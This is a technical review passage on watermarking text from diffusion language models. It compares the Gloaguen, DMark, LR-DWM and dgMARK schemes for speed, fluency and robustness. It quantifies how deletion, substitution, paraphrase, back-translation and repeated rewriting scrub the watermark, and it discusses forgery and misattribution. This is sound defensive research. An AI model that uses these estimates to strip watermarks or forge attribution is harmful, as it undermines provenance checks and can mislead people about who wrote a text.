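
Raban and colleagues criticise Gloaguen and colleagues' scheme for being slow, for producing less fluent text and for not working at temperature 0.

Watermarking adds a modest delay. Gloaguen and colleagues measured an extra 9 milliseconds per token with a one-token context, or 2.7 seconds for a 300-token answer. A faster version, which tilts only the positions about to be filled, runs about as fast as simpler watermarks and is detected equally well. But it relies on random order, which lets the program choose positions before computing the tilt. A sampler that ranks positions by their tilted probabilities must first compute the tilt for every candidate position. DMark avoids repeated computation by storing a table of every pair of tokens, which nearly doubled peak memory use in Raban and colleagues' tests.

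At 99% detection on LLaDA, Raban and colleagues report a perplexity of 6.14 for this scheme, 3.28 for DMark and 3.32 for LR-DWM. This comparison overstates how much the scheme harms fluency, because they ran it with random sampling and the other two at temperature 0. Random sampling gives less fluent text even without a watermark. In Gloaguen and colleagues' main experiment, which used the same Qwen model to measure perplexity, unwatermarked LLaDA text had a perplexity of about 4.8. Against that baseline, the watermark raises perplexity by roughly 30%, and the decoding settings account for most of the gap between the methods.

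The objection about temperature 0 follows from the formula q ∝ p exp(δα). At temperature 0, p is 1 for the model's top token and 0 for every other token. Multiplying 0 by exp(δα) still gives 0, so the tilt changes nothing. A bias on the raw logits can still change the output because it acts before the model picks the top token. If a red token leads with a logit of 5.0 and a green one has 4.2, adding 2 to the green token raises it to 6.2, and the model picks it instead. DMark reached its detection rates on LLaDA at temperature 0 this way.

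Averaging over possible contexts is compatible in principle with greedy decoding. The program could compute the tilt from the ordinary probabilities and add it to the logits before choosing the top token, and the official code already applies the tilt before the temperature. In practice, Hong and No found that greedy decoding with the scheme produced unstable text, and Raban and colleagues had the same problem on Dream at a temperature of 0.2.

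## How the watermark holds up when the text is changed

The detection rates given so far are for unedited model output. People cut sentences, swap words, translate and paraphrase, sometimes to remove the watermark. Researchers use the term "scrubbing" for changing a watermarked text so that the detector no longer flags it.

### What an edit does to the green count

The detector computes a token's colour from the token and its context, so an edit can also change the colour of unedited tokens. Suppose a watermarked text contains "a cup of hot tea" and someone replaces "hot" with "sweet". With a one-token context, the detector now checks whether "sweet" is green after "of" and whether "tea" is green after "sweet". The sampler favoured neither pair, so each has a one-in-four chance of being green.

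If someone replaces a random fraction r of the tokens, a neighbouring pair survives only when both of its tokens do, which has probability (1 − r)². The surplus of green tokens over chance shrinks by the same factor. *Chainwash* (Ameen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) measured an average green share of 0.374 in LLaDA texts with this watermark at δ = 3, which is 0.124 above the chance rate of 0.25. At r = 0.3, 49% of the pairs would survive, so the surplus would fall to 0.061 and the green share to 0.311. A 300-token text would then have 93 green tokens on average, just below the 94 that the detector needs at a 1% false positive rate, so about half of such texts would go undetected.

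Deleting a token weakens detection slightly less than replacing it. Either edit destroys two watermarked pairs, but a replacement creates two random pairs and a deletion creates only one, which adds less noise to the score. If a fraction r of tokens is edited, the z-score should fall to (1 − r)² times its original value after substitution and (1 − r)^1.5 times after deletion.

Raban and colleagues published figures that can be used to check this arithmetic. Their method, LR-DWM, also tests pairs of neighbouring tokens, and its average z-score was 6.65 before the text was edited.

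| Share edited | Deletion, predicted z | Deletion, measured z | Substitution, predicted z | Substitution, measured z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.68 | 5.45 | 5.39 | 5.29 |
| 20% | 4.76 | 4.74 | 4.26 | 4.49 |
| 30% | 3.90 | 3.91 | 3.26 | 3.73 |
| 40% | 3.09 | 3.13 | 2.40 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 2.35 | 2.55 | 1.66 | 2.34 |

The predictions for deletion are close throughout. Substitution did less damage than predicted at the higher rates, probably because the benchmark changed fewer words than its settings suggest. It takes substitutes from WordNet, a database of synonyms, and can't replace a word that has no synonym there. At a nominal substitution rate of 50%, the measured z-score matches what the formula predicts for a rate of about 41%.

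### Scattered edits

Gloaguen and colleagues tested their scheme on LLaDA texts averaging 275 tokens, with a one-token context and δ = 4. Detection at a 1% false positive rate stayed strong until about 30% of the words had been deleted or substituted. The watermark survived more editing than in the illustration above because a larger δ produces more green tokens before any editing. For example, if the green share started at 0.45, replacing 30% of the tokens would still leave about 104 green tokens in 300.

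The watermark held up considerably better when the substituted words suited the surrounding text. Gloaguen and colleagues chose these words with BERT, a language model that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. They attribute the result to their scheme's averaging over possible contexts, which partly watermarks likely variants of a text as well as the text itself.

For example, suppose position 11 is blank and will hold "hot" with probability 0.7 or "iced" with probability 0.3. At position 12, "tea" is green after either word, while "coffee" is green only after "hot". With δ = 4, the expectation boost adds 4 to the logit of "tea" and 2.8 to that of "coffee", which multiplies the odds of "tea" over "coffee" by 3.3. If the sampler then chooses "tea" and later puts "hot" at position 11, "tea" stays green even if an editor changes "hot" to "iced". If "hot" had been filled in before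 position 12, both words would have received the same boost. The protection therefore comes only from tokens chosen while a neighbour was blank, and it covers only substitutes that were likely under the model.

Raban and colleagues found a similar result with LR-DWM, which ignores blank neighbours and so can't watermark likely variants in this way. After 30% context-aware substitution, the detector still flagged 98.5% of LR-DWM texts. The average z-score fell only to 5.31, which is what replacing about 11% of tokens at random would produce. Raban and colleagues attribute the result partly to a shortage of available synonyms. Gloaguen and colleagues used the same toolkit, so this shortage probably explains part of their result too. Repeating the comparison with the same number of words actually changed would show how much Gloaguen and colleagues' averaging contributes.

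The table gives the two rival papers' detection rates at a 1% false positive rate. Wu and colleagues tested both DMark and the naive adaptation.

| Edit | Naive adaptation | DMark | LR-DWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% deleted | 51.2% | 97.2% | 98.8% |
| 20% deleted | 35.4% | 88.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% substituted | 45.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| 20% substituted | 26.6% | 83.6% | 95.3% |

These figures don't show that LR-DWM is more robust. Its texts were 300 tokens long, while Wu and colleagues' main tests used 200, and Raban and colleagues chose a strength at which the detector caught every unedited text. The comparison between DMark and the naive adaptation is more informative because both results come from the same experiment. A watermark that affects more of the tokens starts with a larger surplus and can lose more of it before detection fails.

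Gloaguen and colleagues say that their watermark is about as robust as those for autoregressive models. For random edits, they infer this from the detector that both kinds share, and they tested the robustness of only their own scheme. The inference holds for texts with the same green share and context length, because random edits remove the same proportion of the surplus from each, whatever order the models wrote them in. But the two kinds of watermark may have different green shares at equal text quality, which would also affect how much editing they can survive.

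Hong and No compared their watermark, dgMARK, with the ordinary red-green watermark applied to a diffusion model forced to generate text from left to right. Detection after random edits was comparable, and paraphrasing weakened both methods.

### Paraphrase and translation

Paraphrasing a text changes its word order and sentence structure as well as its vocabulary. The words that survive often end up next to different words, which is enough to spoil a watermark that depends on pairs of adjacent words. Translating a text into another language and back has a similar effect.

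Gloaguen and colleagues tried both, with Chinese as the intermediate language for translation. Each clearly reduced detection, but some of the signal returned in longer texts. Their rivals' detection rates, again at a 1% false positive rate, show how large the loss can be.

| Change | Naive adaptation | DMark | LR-DWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase by a general-purpose language model | 17.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
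| Light paraphrase by a specialised model | 29.6% | 72.6% | – |
| Translation into Chinese and back | – | – | 55.6% |

LR-DWM's much larger loss than DMark's in the first row is hard to attribute to the watermarks, because the two teams used different paraphrasing models. LR-DWM survived scattered edits at least as well as DMark, so a more thorough paraphrase could plausibly explain the difference. A robustness figure for paraphrasing therefore means little without a description of the paraphraser.

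Detection after paraphrasing also depends heavily on the threshold. When Wu and colleagues allowed 5% false positives instead of 1%, DMark's detection rates rose from 51.2% to 80.2% and from 72.6% to 89.2%. Many paraphrased texts evidently keep a surplus of green tokens that is too small to pass the stricter test. An operator could use the looser threshold to estimate how much machine-written text is in a large collection, but it would be a poor basis for accusing an individual, since it flags one in 20 texts that have no watermark.

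### Repeated rewriting

Ameen and colleagues measured how much of Gloaguen and colleagues' watermark remains after language models rewrite a text several times. They started with 1,605 LLaDA texts watermarked at δ = 3, and the detector flagged 87.9% of these before any rewriting. Their threshold allowed 5% false positives, which makes detection easier than in the results above.

The average green share fell from 0.374 to 0.282 after one rewrite and to 0.267 after five. The first rewrite removed about three-quarters of the surplus of green tokens, as much as replacing half the tokens at random would. The next four together removed only about another eighth of the original surplus.

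After one rewrite, the detector flagged between 14% and 41% of texts, depending on how they were rewritten. After five rewrites, average detection rates were in the low teens. Individual rates ranged from 4.86%, about what the detector would flag without a watermark, to about a third of texts.

Ameen and colleagues conclude that repeated rewriting is a much stronger attack than a single rewrite. It does lower detection rates much more, but the rewrites after the first reduce the share of green tokens only slightly. They affect detection because the first rewrite leaves many texts close to the threshold, where losing a few more green tokens changes the verdict.

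A stronger watermark would help only somewhat. If δ = 4 gave a starting green share of 0.45 and one rewrite again removed three-quarters of the surplus, a 300-token text would contain about 90 green tokens. That would be just enough to detect the watermark at a 5% false positive rate, but not at 1%.

Longer text helps more, at least in principle. With the average surplus left after one rewrite, a text would need about 1,000 tokens for an even chance of detection at a 1% false positive rate. After five rewrites, it would need about 3,500. This fits Gloaguen and colleagues' finding that longer texts recover some of the signal, but a short essay or product review has too few tokens to benefit much.

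The rewritten texts stayed close in meaning to the originals, according to one automatic measure that compares numerical representations of two texts and scores a perfect match as 1. The average score was above 0.92 after one rewrite and about 0.86 after five. The score mainly reflects whether two texts are about the same things, so a rewrite can score well even if it drops a date or a "not". Ameen and colleagues recommend adding human judgements.

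The study didn't compare its results with an autoregressive watermark, so it doesn't show that diffusion models are at a disadvantage. Based on the arithmetic of pairs, an ordinary red-green watermark with the same green share and context length would probably hold up about as well.

### Choosing the context length

Gloaguen and colleagues found no significant difference in detection between the contexts they tried when text quality was equal. The choice of context length therefore depends on the trade-off between secrecy and robustness to editing.

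A token is certain to keep its colour only if it and all k tokens in its context survive. If tokens are substituted at random at rate r, the probability of this is (1 − r)^(k+1). The table shows the expected number of green tokens in a 300-token text that starts with a green share of 0.374. The threshold is 94 green tokens.

| Share of tokens replaced | One-token context | Two-token context | Four-token context |
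|---|---|---|---|
| None | 112 | 112 | 112 |
| 10% | 105 | 102 | 97 |
| 20% | 99 | 94 | 87 |
| 30% | 93 | 88 | 81 |
| 50% | 84 | 80 | 76 |

With a one-token context, the average text stays above the threshold until about 29% of the tokens have changed, compared with about 13% for a four-token context.

The formula describes SumHash, where changing any context token changes the green list. With MinHash, the list changes only if an edit replaces the lowest-ranked context token or introduces one with a lower rank. If ranks are spread evenly and 30% of the text changes, 41% of tokens stay the same and keep their green list under MinHash with a four-token context. This compares with 17% under SumHash with four tokens and 49% with a one-token context. But because a single token determines each MinHash list, the method loses some of the secrecy that a longer context is meant to provide.

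Gloaguen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that attackers can learn enough about a short-context watermark to remove it or forge it in other text. Their scheme has the same weakness because it uses the same detector, but they consider it secure against these attacks when the context is longer. An operator worried about forgery would do better with a context of two or more tokens, though one token is better if the main concern is casual editing.

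dgMARK relies on whether a token's position is odd or even instead of on its context, so replacing a token affects only that token, and 70% of the matches remain when 30% of the text changes. Insertions and deletions are harder to handle because each one shifts all the later tokens by one position and turns matches into mismatches. Hong and No therefore examine short stretches of text and count an unusually low number of matches as evidence too. Their detector still worked after edits to 40% of the tokens. They acknowledge that formal security against a well-resourced attacker is still an open problem, and suggest changing the hash periodically to make the key harder to infer.

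Forging a watermark can do more harm than removing one to escape detection, because a forger can make a model's operator appear responsible for text the model never produced. A robust watermark also allows a cruder deception that doesn't require the key. Someone could change a few words of a harmless answer from the model to make it offensive or false, and the detector would still attribute it to the model. In the illustration above, a text with 10% of its tokens replaced still has 105 green tokens, well above the threshold.
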